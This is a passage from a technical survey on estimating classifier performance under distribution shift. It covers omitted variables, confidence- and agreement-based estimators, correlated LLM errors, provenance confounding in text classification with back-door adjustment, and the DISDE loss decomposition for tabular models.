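An evaluator might hope to find out from the data which of these situations holds. The following construction rules that out in general. Keep the source P and the target's feature distribution q(w) fixed, and define two target populations:

$$Q_1(w,u) = q(w)\,P(u \mid w), \qquad Q_2(w,u) = q(w)\,r(u \mid w),$$

where *r* is any other distribution over values of U that occur with *w* in the source. The expected loss given both variables is g(w,u) everywhere, so covariate shift would hold in both cases for someone who could see U. The true losses are

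$$L_1 = \sum_w q(w)\,g_s(w) = L_s, \qquad L_2 = \sum_w q(w)\sum_u r(u \mid w)\,g(w,u)$$

These differ unless U has no effect on the loss or its effects cancel. Yet the evaluator has only labelled source cases, which come from P either way, and target features, which come from q(w) either way. Any particular dataset is exactly as probable under Q₁ as under Q₂, so any estimator $\hat L$ gives the same distribution of answers under both. By the triangle inequality,

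$$|\hat L - L_1| + |\hat L - L_2| \ge |L_1 - L_2|,$$

so in at least one of the two populations the average error is at least half the gap.

In the earlier example with reviews of equal length, the true error rate is 16% if 20% of target reviews are sarcastic and 28% if 60% are. Any method's estimate will be off by an average of at least 6 points in at least one of these cases.

This argument does not depend on the sample sizes, so more data of the same kind do not help. A better estimate of the density ratio does not help either, because α_s is the same for both targets. Double robustness does not help because the argument holds even if the evaluator knows α_s and g_s perfectly.

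Suppose U marks the cases that the model gets wrong. If the source contains both right and wrong predictions at every value of W, the target error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on *r*. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about U.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a related result for the full input. Even with perfect knowledge of the source and of the target inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the assumptions leave a single possible distribution of labels given inputs, because if they leave two, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. In their example, which is a more general version of the reviews with praise, the same source data and target inputs are compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, but the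 error rate differs between the two. Other assumptions about the shift can also make performance identifiable. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves this for the case where the labels and a few features shift together.

Leest and colleagues show what a wrong choice costs. Alongside importance weighting they tested optimal transport, which pairs each new case with a labelled one and keeps the old label. That amounts to assuming that the recording has changed and the people have not. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1 score of their model for subscribers likely to leave:

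| What really changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, but otherwise did worse than doing nothing. Leest and colleagues propose determining which assumption holds by using information from outside the features, such as logs of whether a step in the data pipeline failed.

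### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many methods nevertheless estimate accuracy on unlabelled data from the model's own outputs, and some do it well. Suppose a classifier is right on 84% of source cases, and its average confidence (the probability it gives its chosen answer) is 90% in the source and 82% in the target.

The simplest method uses the average confidence on the target, 82%, as the estimate. This assumes that the model is calibrated on the target, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and so on. Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy, which gives 84 − 8 = 76%. This assumes that accuracy falls point for point with confidence. Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, uses the threshold that 84% of source cases exceed. If 70% of target cases exceed it, the estimate is 70%.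 This assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still equals the accuracy on the target.

In Garg and colleagues' tests on new versions of ImageNet, a standard image collection, the best variant of their method missed the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with about 6 for the other two. On one dataset where the target contained kinds of object absent from the training data, its error rose to 18 points, and the others missed by about 29. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such measures. The most reliable also took account of how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, since a model that performs poorly often assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes.

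Those are good results, but Deng and colleagues tested on images, where the label for a given input seldom changes. Confidence can reflect a variable that the evaluator's encoder has lost, for example if the model's confidence is lower on sarcastic reviews, but not a variable that was never in the input. In the forum with the new definition of hate speech, the comments and the model's confidences are the same, so both the threshold method and the difference of confidences return exactly the source accuracy, however many labels have changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same failure in systems for risk decisions, where a model can remain confident in predictions that have become wrong. It adds that methods that track the uncertainty step by step can be reliable when drift is gradual, but not when it is abrupt.

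These methods can also fail when a model has learned to rely on an attribute that merely accompanies the label, such as the background of a photograph. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of these methods, reports that they fail when the mix of subgroups changes and the attribute and label are strongly correlated. On subgroups without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Garg and colleagues had proved that their threshold stays correct when such a correlation changes, but only for a simple linear classifier with one dependable feature whose distribution given the label does not change. When that feature's range shrinks in the target data, their method overestimates accuracy. The benchmark results suggest that this simple case is a poor guide to real image models.

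### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Other methods compare several models. One method trains the same network twice with different random seeds and uses the rate at which the two resulting models disagree on the target data as the estimated error rate. This again requires calibration on the target data. Garg and colleagues found that this estimate was off by about 18 points on Amazon reviews, where their own method was off by 1.6.

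*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many networks. If each network's accuracy on new data is plotted against its accuracy on old data, the points often fall on a straight line, and the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on nearly the same line. An evaluator can fit the line to the agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data. The paper does not claim that the pattern is universal, and recommends checking that the agreement rates lie on a line. That check uses no labels, so it cannot detect a change in the labels.

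Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, sample alternative versions of a deployed model's last layer and record their largest disagreement with the deployed model, first on held-out source data and then on new inputs. An unusually large disagreement on the new inputs sets off an alarm. Their guarantee of catching a harmful shift depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labelling. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, the alarm goes off only at its preset false-alarm rate, even if the labels have changed. For decision trees that learn from a stream of data, *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) hypothesises that disagreement is unreliable because the trees adapt too little.

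All these methods need models to make different mistakes, but models trained on the same data lack the same variables and tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Comparing repeated answers from a single model works little better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to each question on a graduate-level science test. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, now an old model, were the same, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

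How far shared errors can hide follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they are both wrong on 0.5% of examples when their errors are independent, and on up to 5% when the errors overlap completely. Estimators based on agreement between models typically assume that errors are independent given the true label, and nobody can check this assumption without labels.

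Gorbett and colleagues use logic to detect some shared errors without labels. They ask two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whatever the population. In tests on 15 language models, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone established a figure of at least 11%. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Without labels, the only upper bound on the rate of shared errors is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. Gorbett and colleagues prove that neither this bound nor the lower bound from contradictions can be tightened.

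## Text classification when the link between label and source changes

In the sarcasm examples, the omitted variable became more or less common in the target. A text classifier can also fail when a variable's link to the label changes, even if the variable is easy to read from the text and stays as common as before.

Suppose a classifier flags clinical notes that mention drug abuse. Half the labelled notes come from hospital A, where 80% are positive, and half from hospital B, where 20% are. The two hospitals use different abbreviations, so their notes are easy to tell apart. A classifier that has learned only to distinguish the hospitals labels every note from A positive and every note from B negative. It is right 80% of the time, including on held-out notes from the same population. If the rates at the two hospitals then reverse, its accuracy falls to 20%.

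| Notes | Share, source and target | Positive in source | Positive in target | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 100% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Half the notes are still positive and half still come from A, so checking either share would not reveal a problem. If W includes only the hospital, the density ratio is 1 for every note, so every adjusted estimate stays at 80%.

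Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, use the term "confounding shift" for cases where a variable Z influences both the text and the label, and the distribution of the label given Z changes between training and use. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this "provenance shift" when Z is where the text came from.

The link between label and source often arises by accident from how the data were collected. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, studied 2,528 notes on chronic-pain patients in Washington state and 1,877 discharge notes from MIMIC, an intensive-care database. The notes documented drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington cases and 19.8% of the MIMIC cases. The researchers attribute the gap to how each site's notes were sampled, not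 to how common drug abuse was there. The rates would probably be different in the notes a classifier processed in routine use.

Sometimes the link reverses without anyone resampling the data. *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) used speeches from the Canadian Parliament to predict a member's party. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so language typical of a governing party indicated a Liberal in the 36th and a Conservative in the 39th.

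### Why recording the hospital is not enough

The covariance formula requires a variable U that makes the expected loss the same in both populations. Recording each note's hospital does not meet this requirement, because the classifier's error rate on notes from A is 20% in the source and 80% in the target. In the earlier example of reviewers who received free products, recording the gift would have been enough, because only the share of such reviewers changed.

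Some further variable must account for the change in the hospitals' rates. Suppose an addiction service refers some of the patients, and at both hospitals 90% of notes on referred patients are positive, compared with 10% of notes on other patients. In the source, referred patients account for 87.5% of A's notes and 12.5% of B's, so 80% of A's notes and 20% of B's are positive. Both pairs of figures are reversed in the target. At A, the classifier labels every note positive, so in both populations it is wrong on 10% of notes on referred patients and 90% of the others. Reweighting by hospital and referral together gives A's true target error rate, 0.125 × 10% + 0.875 × 90% = 80%, and the same calculation works for B. In Ding and colleagues' data, whatever led someone to select a note for annotation would play the role of referral.

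An evaluator without such a variable can assume a different kind of stability, namely that the distribution of the text given the label and the hospital stays the same. Positive notes from A then read as they did before, and so do the notes in the other three combinations. If *a(y,z)* is the classifier's accuracy on source notes with label *y* from hospital *z*, and *q(y,z)* is the share of such notes in the target, then

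$$\text{target accuracy} = \sum_{y,z} q(y,z)\,a(y,z)$$

The classifier that recognises only the hospital has an accuracy of 1 on positive notes from A and negative notes from B, and 0 on the rest. These two groups each make up 10% of the target, so the formula gives an accuracy of 20%.

The target shares still have to be estimated. If the target notes record the hospital, the label-shift calculation from the previous section can be applied within each hospital. For example, if 70% of hospital A's positive notes and 10% of its negative notes name a drug, and 22% of its target notes do, then 20% of its target notes are positive. The label-shift assumption fails if, for example, hospital A adopts a new note template or starts to see milder cases.

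Tan and colleagues give a condition that protects a classifier against changes in the shares: among texts with the same label, its predictions must not depend on provenance. Its performance then stays constant as long as the overall mix of labels does. For example, a classifier that is right on 75% of positive and 75% of negative notes at either hospital scores 75% before and after the reversal. On held-out source data, however, it would score lower than the classifier that recognises only the hospital.

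### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta's remedy changes the classifier instead of the performance estimate. They adapted a formula that Judea Pearl developed for estimating causal effects, though they make no causal claim: as they remark, it would be strange to assert that using a word causes a person to have a label. The method needs the provenance (or other confounder) of the training texts but not of the new ones. For the two hospitals it works as follows:

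1. Add the hospital to the text features of each labelled note, and fit a classifier for the label given text and hospital, p(y | x, z).
2. Compute each hospital's share of the training notes, p(z).
3. For a new note, calculate the probability of a positive label twice, once as if the note came from A and once as if it came from B.
4. Average the two probabilities, using the shares from step 2 as weights:

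$$p_{\text{adj}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x,z)\,p(z)$$

An ordinary classifier in effect computes the same sum with p(z | x) in place of p(z). It infers the hospital from the abbreviations and then applies that hospital's rate. For a note from hospital A with no evidence about drugs either way, an ordinary classifier gives an 80% probability of being positive, while the adjusted one gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If the note contains a phrase four times as common in positive notes as in negative ones, the odds rise fourfold, from 4 to 16 for hospital A (a probability of 94%) and from 1/4 to 1 for hospital B (50%). The adjusted classifier averages these two probabilities and gives 72%, whichever hospital the note came from.

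This works only if the fitted model assigns the hospital's effect to the added feature and not to A's abbreviations. Otherwise, switching the feature in step 3 does not remove the effect. When the abbreviations identify the hospital perfectly, the data cannot distinguish between the two. Landeiro and Culotta rely on their logistic regression's penalty on large weights. Using one highly predictive feature incurs a smaller penalty than using many weak ones, so the weights shrink on words that merely indicate the confounder. Giving the added feature a value of 10 instead of 1 strengthens this shrinkage, because a smaller weight on it then makes the same contribution to the prediction.

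In the 2016 experiments, classifiers predicted whether 6,000 Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder, and whether film reviews were positive, with the horror genre as the confounder. Sampling varied the association between label and confounder from 10% to 90% in the training and test sets, while keeping the overall shares of labels and confounders fixed. In one dataset, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as training and test data diverged. In one setting, adjusting for the confounder raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. The 2018 paper reports gains of up to 20 points for very large shifts, but also warns against over-adjustment, because controlling for some variables made the classifier less accurate.

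The direction of the shift matters too. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 of the clinical notes, with positive rates of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, and tested them on 500 others with different rates. Let *s* be MIMIC's share of the notes, *c* the overall positive rate and *R* the ratio of MIMIC's positive rate to Washington's. Fixing *s* and *c* and choosing *R* then determines both rates:

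$$p_{\text{Washington}} = \frac{c}{1-s+sR}, \qquad p_{\text{MIMIC}} = R\,p_{\text{Washington}}$$

With equal shares, the training data have *c* = 0.35 and *R* = 0.4. Setting *R* to 2.5 in the test data swaps the two rates and leaves the overall rate at 35%. Ding and colleagues ran 1,287 such settings five times each and scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. This score measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect).

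With word presence as the features, the ordinary classifier scored between 0.87 and 0.95 depending on the shift, and the adjusted one between 0.90 and 0.94. Adjustment raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04 when the positive notes moved towards MIMIC. When they moved further towards Washington, the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the adjusted one, as expected, because the hospital had become an even more reliable clue than in training. A test on held-out source data therefore overestimates the ordinary classifier's performance when the association weakens or reverses, and underestimates it when the association strengthens.

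Representations from large pretrained models do not remove the problem. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same notes and on hate speech, reports how steeply the score changed with the logarithm of *R*. On the notes, with 20% of cases positive, the slope was 0.012 for text features from the language model Llama 2 and 0.016 for word presence. Adjustment cut the slope for another encoder, Sentence-BERT, from 0.035 to 0.005.

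### Confounders that nobody recorded

Back-door adjustment needs the confounder in the training data, and texts seldom come with their writers' gender, age or income. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, trained a second classifier to guess gender from tweets and used the guesses as a proxy. Wrong guesses weaken the apparent correlation between gender and the label, so adjustment removes too little of gender's influence. To correct for this, they estimated the true correlation *r* from the observed one, *r′*:

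$$r = r'\sqrt{1+\frac{V_e}{V_z}}$$

Here V_z is the estimated variance of gender, and V_e is the estimated variance of the errors in guessing it. The researchers then flipped guesses until the observed correlation was close to the estimated one, and applied back-door adjustment as usual.

When the gender classifier had an F1 score of 0.78, the correction raised the F1 score for predicting location by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, about as much as knowing the true gender. When the gender classifier's score fell below about 0.65, the correction did worse than using the uncorrected guesses. In a second task, predicting who smokes, the adjusted classifiers were about 5 points worse than an ordinary one when the association had not changed.

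*Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method intended to remove confounders that nobody has named. The task was to predict the native language of people writing in English. An ordinary classifier relied largely on topic, since a post that mentioned Helsinki or saunas was probably by a Finn. Kumar and colleagues built topic scores from the words most associated with each language. They then trained the classifier against a series of adversaries, which are networks trained to recover the topics from the classifier's internal representation. A single adversary was not enough, because the classifier still encoded the topics in another form.

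The method was tested on Reddit posts, with training on forums about Europe and testing on unrelated forums, and on essays by applicants to American universities, with testing on essay questions absent from the training data. It gained 2 points on the new essay questions but lost almost 3 on the new forums. A possible reason for the loss is that place names are rarer in the unrelated forums, so the cue had mostly disappeared and ignoring it brought little benefit.

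Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, start from a hidden variable U whose link to the text changes, while its overall distribution and the label given text and U do not:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid u,x)\,p(u \mid x)$$

Only the last factor changes, but that is enough to change how likely each label is given the text. Recording U and adjusting for it would work here, unlike recording the hospital, but nobody has recorded U, so Yu and colleagues look for a stand-in. They compare the representations of a text before and after fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on the task) and treat what the two share as stable. They treat surface features from an early layer as sensitive to the shift. The final prediction uses both parts but averages over surface features from other texts, much as back-door adjustment averages over hospitals.

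In their main test, they added tags naming Amazon or Yelp to product and business reviews. The tag matched the review's sentiment 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the most severe test. Another test used common words such as "and" and "the" instead of tags. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the native-language tasks and F1 scores out of 100 for the reviews. "Modified" means topic removal in the first two rows and causal fine-tuning in the others.

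| Task | Ordinary, source test | Ordinary, after shift | Modified, source test | Modified, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language, Reddit | 52.5 | 25.7 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Native language, essays | 62.0 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| Sentiment, Amazon and Yelp tags | 91.4 | 37.8 | 90.6 | 49.2 |
| Sentiment, common words, Yelp | 92.9 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 58.4 |
| Sentiment, common words, Amazon | 92.4 | 49.3 | 92.4 | 56.4 |

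In four of the five rows, the ordinary and modified classifiers score within one point of each other on the source test. The source test fails to predict most of the drop in performance on new data, and its scores give almost no reason to prefer the classifier that will drop less.

Causal fine-tuning reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. With the tags, it scored 49.2, slightly above the 47.4 for a simpler method that averages the model's weights over the course of training. Weight averaging did better in the common-word tests in the table. When Yu and colleagues gave causal fine-tuning two identical representations to compare, its score fell to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that all their shifts are artificial.

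As the share of matching tags drops from 90% to 10% in equal steps, the ordinary classifier's score with the tags falls in an almost exactly straight line, from 91.4 to 78.1, 64.8, 51.4 and 37.8. This would happen if the classifier were right on about 98% of reviews with a matching tag and 31% of the others, and only the mix changed. The drop can't be predicted from the overall score of 91.4 alone, but an evaluator who knew about the tags could have predicted it by measuring both accuracies on the held-out source reviews, a tenth of which have the wrong tag.

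### Balancing the training data

Tan and colleagues' toolkit, released in May 2026, makes such tests routine. In their experiments, half the texts are positive and half come from each of two origins. About 20% of the texts from one origin are positive and about 80% from the other, and these rates reverse in the test data, as in the two-hospital example. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and scored it by its accuracy on the origin where it did worse. Three of the tasks use an attribute such as the patient's sex instead of the origin.

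The simplest remedy, discarding training texts until label and source are unrelated, was the most effective. Recognising a text's source then no longer helps the classifier predict its label.

| Task | Origin or attribute | Ordinary training, after reversal | Balanced training, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Institution | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital | Route of admission | 0.37 | 0.47 |
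| Hate speech | Dataset | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Death in hospital | Sex | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of black people | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Fiction or not | 0.36 | 0.63 |

On the first three tasks, balanced training averaged 0.65 and ordinary training 0.57. The more elaborate methods, including adversaries like those of Kumar and colleagues, averaged between 0.56 and 0.62. Balancing does not fully solve the problem, however, since a score of 0.47 is worse than a coin toss. It also discards a lot of data when the confounder has many rare categories, because the rarest one limits how much can be kept.

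Tan and colleagues left back-door adjustment out of the main comparison because its designers did not intend it for models whose text representation is also being trained. In a side test with default settings, it did better than ordinary training on two of five tasks and worse on the other three, including the clinical notes (0.52 against 0.83). It probably did worse on those three tasks because a network that can change its text features can store the hospital's effect in them instead of leaving it to the added feature.

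Scores on unshifted data poorly predicted scores after the reversal, even among runs of the same method that differed only in their random seed. The ratio of the two positive rates in the test data predicted them much better. On the three tasks with real differences of origin, a linear function of the logarithm of that ratio explained 86% to 97% of the variation in the score. Much of this relationship follows from the design, because the test sets differ only in their proportions of the four combinations of label and origin.

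Tan and colleagues recommend using that relationship as a stress test. They suggest resampling the labelled data to a range of ratios before deployment, recording the model's score at each one, and then using the ratio in the incoming data to estimate performance. Finding that ratio requires some labels from the target data, or an assumption like the one behind the drug-name calculation. Resampling also requires a record of where each labelled example came from.

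## Tabular prediction: how much performance missing variables cost, and what restores it

If a table has no data on education, the other columns can at best indicate it roughly, whereas someone who suspects that a text encoder has missed sarcasm can reread the original reviews. A missing column is therefore a plausible explanation when a tabular model does worse in a new place. A modest number of labels from that place is enough to measure how much of the drop in performance missing columns could explain.

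### Splitting the loss into parts

A model can do worse on a target population because the target contains more hard cases, or because cases with the same recorded features have become harder. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates these two causes with a method called DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"). The method suits an evaluator who has enough target labels to test a model but too few to train a new one.

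The comparison has to use the same mix of cases in both populations, and it can only use cases that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, S:

$$s(w) \propto \frac{p(w)\,q(w)}{p(w)+q(w)}$$

It is high where both populations have many cases and close to zero where either has few. Nobody can draw a sample from S, but an evaluator can imitate one:

1. Train a "domain classifier" on equal numbers of source and target cases, as when estimating the density ratio.
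2. Weight each source case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss in each population.

A case that obviously belongs to one population gets a weight near zero. The weights are probabilities, so they never exceed 1, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit. If the samples differ in size, the evaluator has to correct the probabilities for the difference. The classifier should only score cases it was not trained on.

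Let g_s(W) be the expected loss given the features in the source, as before, and g_s^Q(W) the same thing in the target. The change in loss is then a sum of three terms:

$$L - E_P[\ell] = \underbrace{E_S[g_s]-E_P[g_s]}_{\text{source to shared}} + \underbrace{E_S[g_s^Q-g_s]}_{\text{conditional shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[g_s^Q]-E_S[g_s^Q]}_{\text{shared to target}}$$

The outer terms change the mix of cases while keeping the loss for each kind of case fixed, and the middle term does the reverse. Suppose a model predicts who has a job, and the only observed feature is whether a person is under 40.

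| People | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 40% | 64% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 60% | 36% | 30% | 40% |

The error rate is 14% in the source and 32% in the target. On the shared mix, it is 17.2% with the source's error rates (0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 30%) and 27.2% with the target's. The 18-point rise therefore splits into 3.2 points for moving from the source to the shared mix, 10 points for conditional shift, and 4.8 points for moving from the shared mix to the target.

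The conditional-shift term is closely related to the omitted-variable bias, which is the average of the same difference, g_s^Q − g_s, over the target instead of over S. In the table the difference is 10 points in both age groups, so both averages are 10 points, and the age-adjusted estimate of 22% is 10 points too low. The two averages can differ when the change depends on W. If the error rate had stayed at 10% for people under 40 and risen from 30% to 50% for the others, the DISDE term would be 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points, but the bias would be 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. DISDE gives less weight to cases that are rare in the source, and those may be the ones that changed most.

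### West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues tried the method on 2018 US census data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people in West Virginia were employed, and deliberately left educational attainment out of the features. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of being employed in the two states.

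In the decomposition in the first row of the table below, conditional shift accounts for 6.29 of the 8.42 points lost, with a standard error of about 1 point. Cai and colleagues suggest that an analyst who saw this result might look for an important unrecorded variable, think of education, and add it. They added education and trained a new model on data from West Virginia alone, which had an accuracy of 70% in Maryland.

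| Model and target | Source to shared | Conditional shift | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia model without education, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Model trained only on people up to 25, used on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Model trained mostly on people up to 25, used on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
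| Satellite images, training that hides the population | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

*Points of accuracy lost.*

The two models trained on young people needed other remedies. When the training data included no older people, collecting data on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When it included too few, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The Maryland result is a clear demonstration, but the researchers knew which variable to restore because they had removed education themselves. Education helps predict employment in any state, so part of the increase from 61% to 70% may be improvement that would have occurred even without a shift. Applying DISDE again to the new model would show how much conditional shift remained.

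The satellite rows show how a training method can create an omitted variable. The task was to classify land use, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. One network had ordinary training, and the other was trained to make source and target look alike in its internal representation, which served as W. The differences visible in W nearly vanished, and conditional shift rose from about zero to 5.29 points, while the total loss hardly changed (7.40 points against 7.03). The differences between old and new images still affected the errors, but W no longer contained them.

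### What the decomposition cannot settle

DISDE needs labels from the target because g_s^Q is an average of target losses. Like the covariance formula, DISDE applies to average losses but not directly to an F1 score.

A large conditional-shift term can also come from changes in measurement error or in people's behaviour, according to Cai and colleagues, so it does not establish that a variable is missing. Suppose Maryland's residents had been as educated as West Virginia's, but its employers had hired differently. Without an education column, the data could have looked the same. Adding education would then have fixed nothing, and the analyst would have had to collect Maryland data and retrain.

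One way to tell the explanations apart is to record the suspected variable and repeat the decomposition. DISDE allows this even if the model itself ignores the variable. If education explains the whole change, the conditional-shift term falls to zero and the outer terms absorb the loss, but if employers behave differently, the conditional-shift term remains. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) automates part of this search with a method called SHIFT, which tests whether a change in one variable or a small set of them explains the performance change in every subgroup, within a chosen tolerance. Looking at subgroups helps because opposite changes can cancel in the average. But the search covers only recorded variables, and an expert still has to decide which flagged variable is the real cause.

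### Populations that barely overlap

The model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17.43 points, and DISDE attributed the whole loss to the mix of cases. That result was almost unavoidable because the source contained nobody over 25, so there was no source error rate for older people to compare with the target's. The decomposition would have been the same even if the relationship between older people's features and their employment had been different in the source.

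Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of conditional shift (which they call concept shift) is ill-defined when the source has no cases at some of the target's feature values. The measure averages the difference between source and target labels at the same features. Where the source has no cases, any source label distribution is consistent with the source data, so the average is arbitrary and no sample is enough to estimate it.

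They propose comparing neighbours instead. Optimal transport pairs source cases with target cases that have similar features, with a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. Covariate shift is then roughly the average distance between the features in a pair, and conditional shift is the average distance between the label distributions. These lead to a bound on the target loss:

$$L \le E_P[\ell] + c_1 \times \text{covariate shift} + c_2 \times \text{conditional shift}$$

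The constants depend on how sharply the loss can change with the model's inputs and with the label. In one test, models predicted the thermal stability of mutated enzymes from 20 features. The data covered about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families, with 60 families serving as the source and each of the other 120 as a separate target. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the true errors, and Chen and Xia conclude that conditional shift was the main reason models failed on new families.

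The new quantity is well defined even without overlap, but it no longer isolates a change in the relationship between features and labels. Suppose there is a single feature and the label always equals it. If the feature is 0 for every source case and 1 for every target case, the paired labels differ by 1. This difference counts as conditional shift even though the relationship between feature and label is the same in both populations.

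A second difficulty is that noise can make the estimate too high. In practice the estimator compares individual labels, so if every label is a coin toss in both populations, half the pairs disagree and the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is zero. Chen and Xia prove that the excess is limited by how unpredictable the labels are. An omitted variable makes labels less predictable from W even if its distribution has not changed, so the estimate tends to be too high when variables are missing. The method also requires target labels.

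### Adding columns that are not causes

If conditional shift comes from missing variables, the obvious remedy is to record more of them. Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding undermines the common advice to use only features that cause the outcome, which is based on the idea that causal relationships should hold everywhere. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and whether a household receives food stamps. The link between income and food stamps then differs between states, even if income is a cause. A feature that carries information about the policies can make up for some of the difference, even if it causes nothing.

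They illustrate this with simulated data, in which the hidden variable and the features follow

$$X = 0.3U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X - 2U + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{each proxy} = 0.1U + \text{noise}$$

The mean of U was −2 or 2 in the training populations and 0 or 4 in the test populations. The squared error fell as the number of proxies rose from 0 to 20, and also when a single proxy became less noisy. Adding proxies helps because each one is only weakly correlated with U. If U and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation with U within a population is 0.10 for one proxy and 0.41 for the average of twenty.

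In a related simulation, Y rose with X within each population, but a regression on X alone gave a negative slope. Adding summaries of X for each population, such as its mean and quantiles, was enough to correct the sign. An evaluator can compute these summaries even when the target data has no labels.

Reddy and colleagues used real data from eight tabular benchmarks, including hospital readmission, income and food stamps. Nastl and Hardt had earlier sorted the columns into those that clearly cause the outcome, those that arguably do, and the rest. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on populations absent from the training data.

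| Training method | Causal columns only | Causal and arguably causal | All columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM (seeks relationships stable across populations) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREX (penalises differences in loss between populations) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

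With every method, using all columns gave higher accuracy than using only the causal ones. Most of the gain usually came from the arguably causal columns, and with three of the five methods, adding the rest reduced accuracy slightly. For estimating performance, the gap between source and target accuracy matters more than accuracy alone. With XGBoost, the gap shrank from 11.3 points with the causal columns to 8.2 with all of them. With the neural network, it shrank from 10.8 to 8.1 when the arguably causal columns were added, then rose to 10.4 when the rest were added.

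These results fit the hidden-confounding explanation but don't establish it. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal columns conservatively, so the smallest set probably leaves out real causes, and adding those back would improve prediction even without confounding. Reddy and colleagues measured conditional shift directly, by estimating how many bits of information the population adds about the label once the features are known, but their estimates are also unreliable. The value cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes/no label, yet seven of their eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13.

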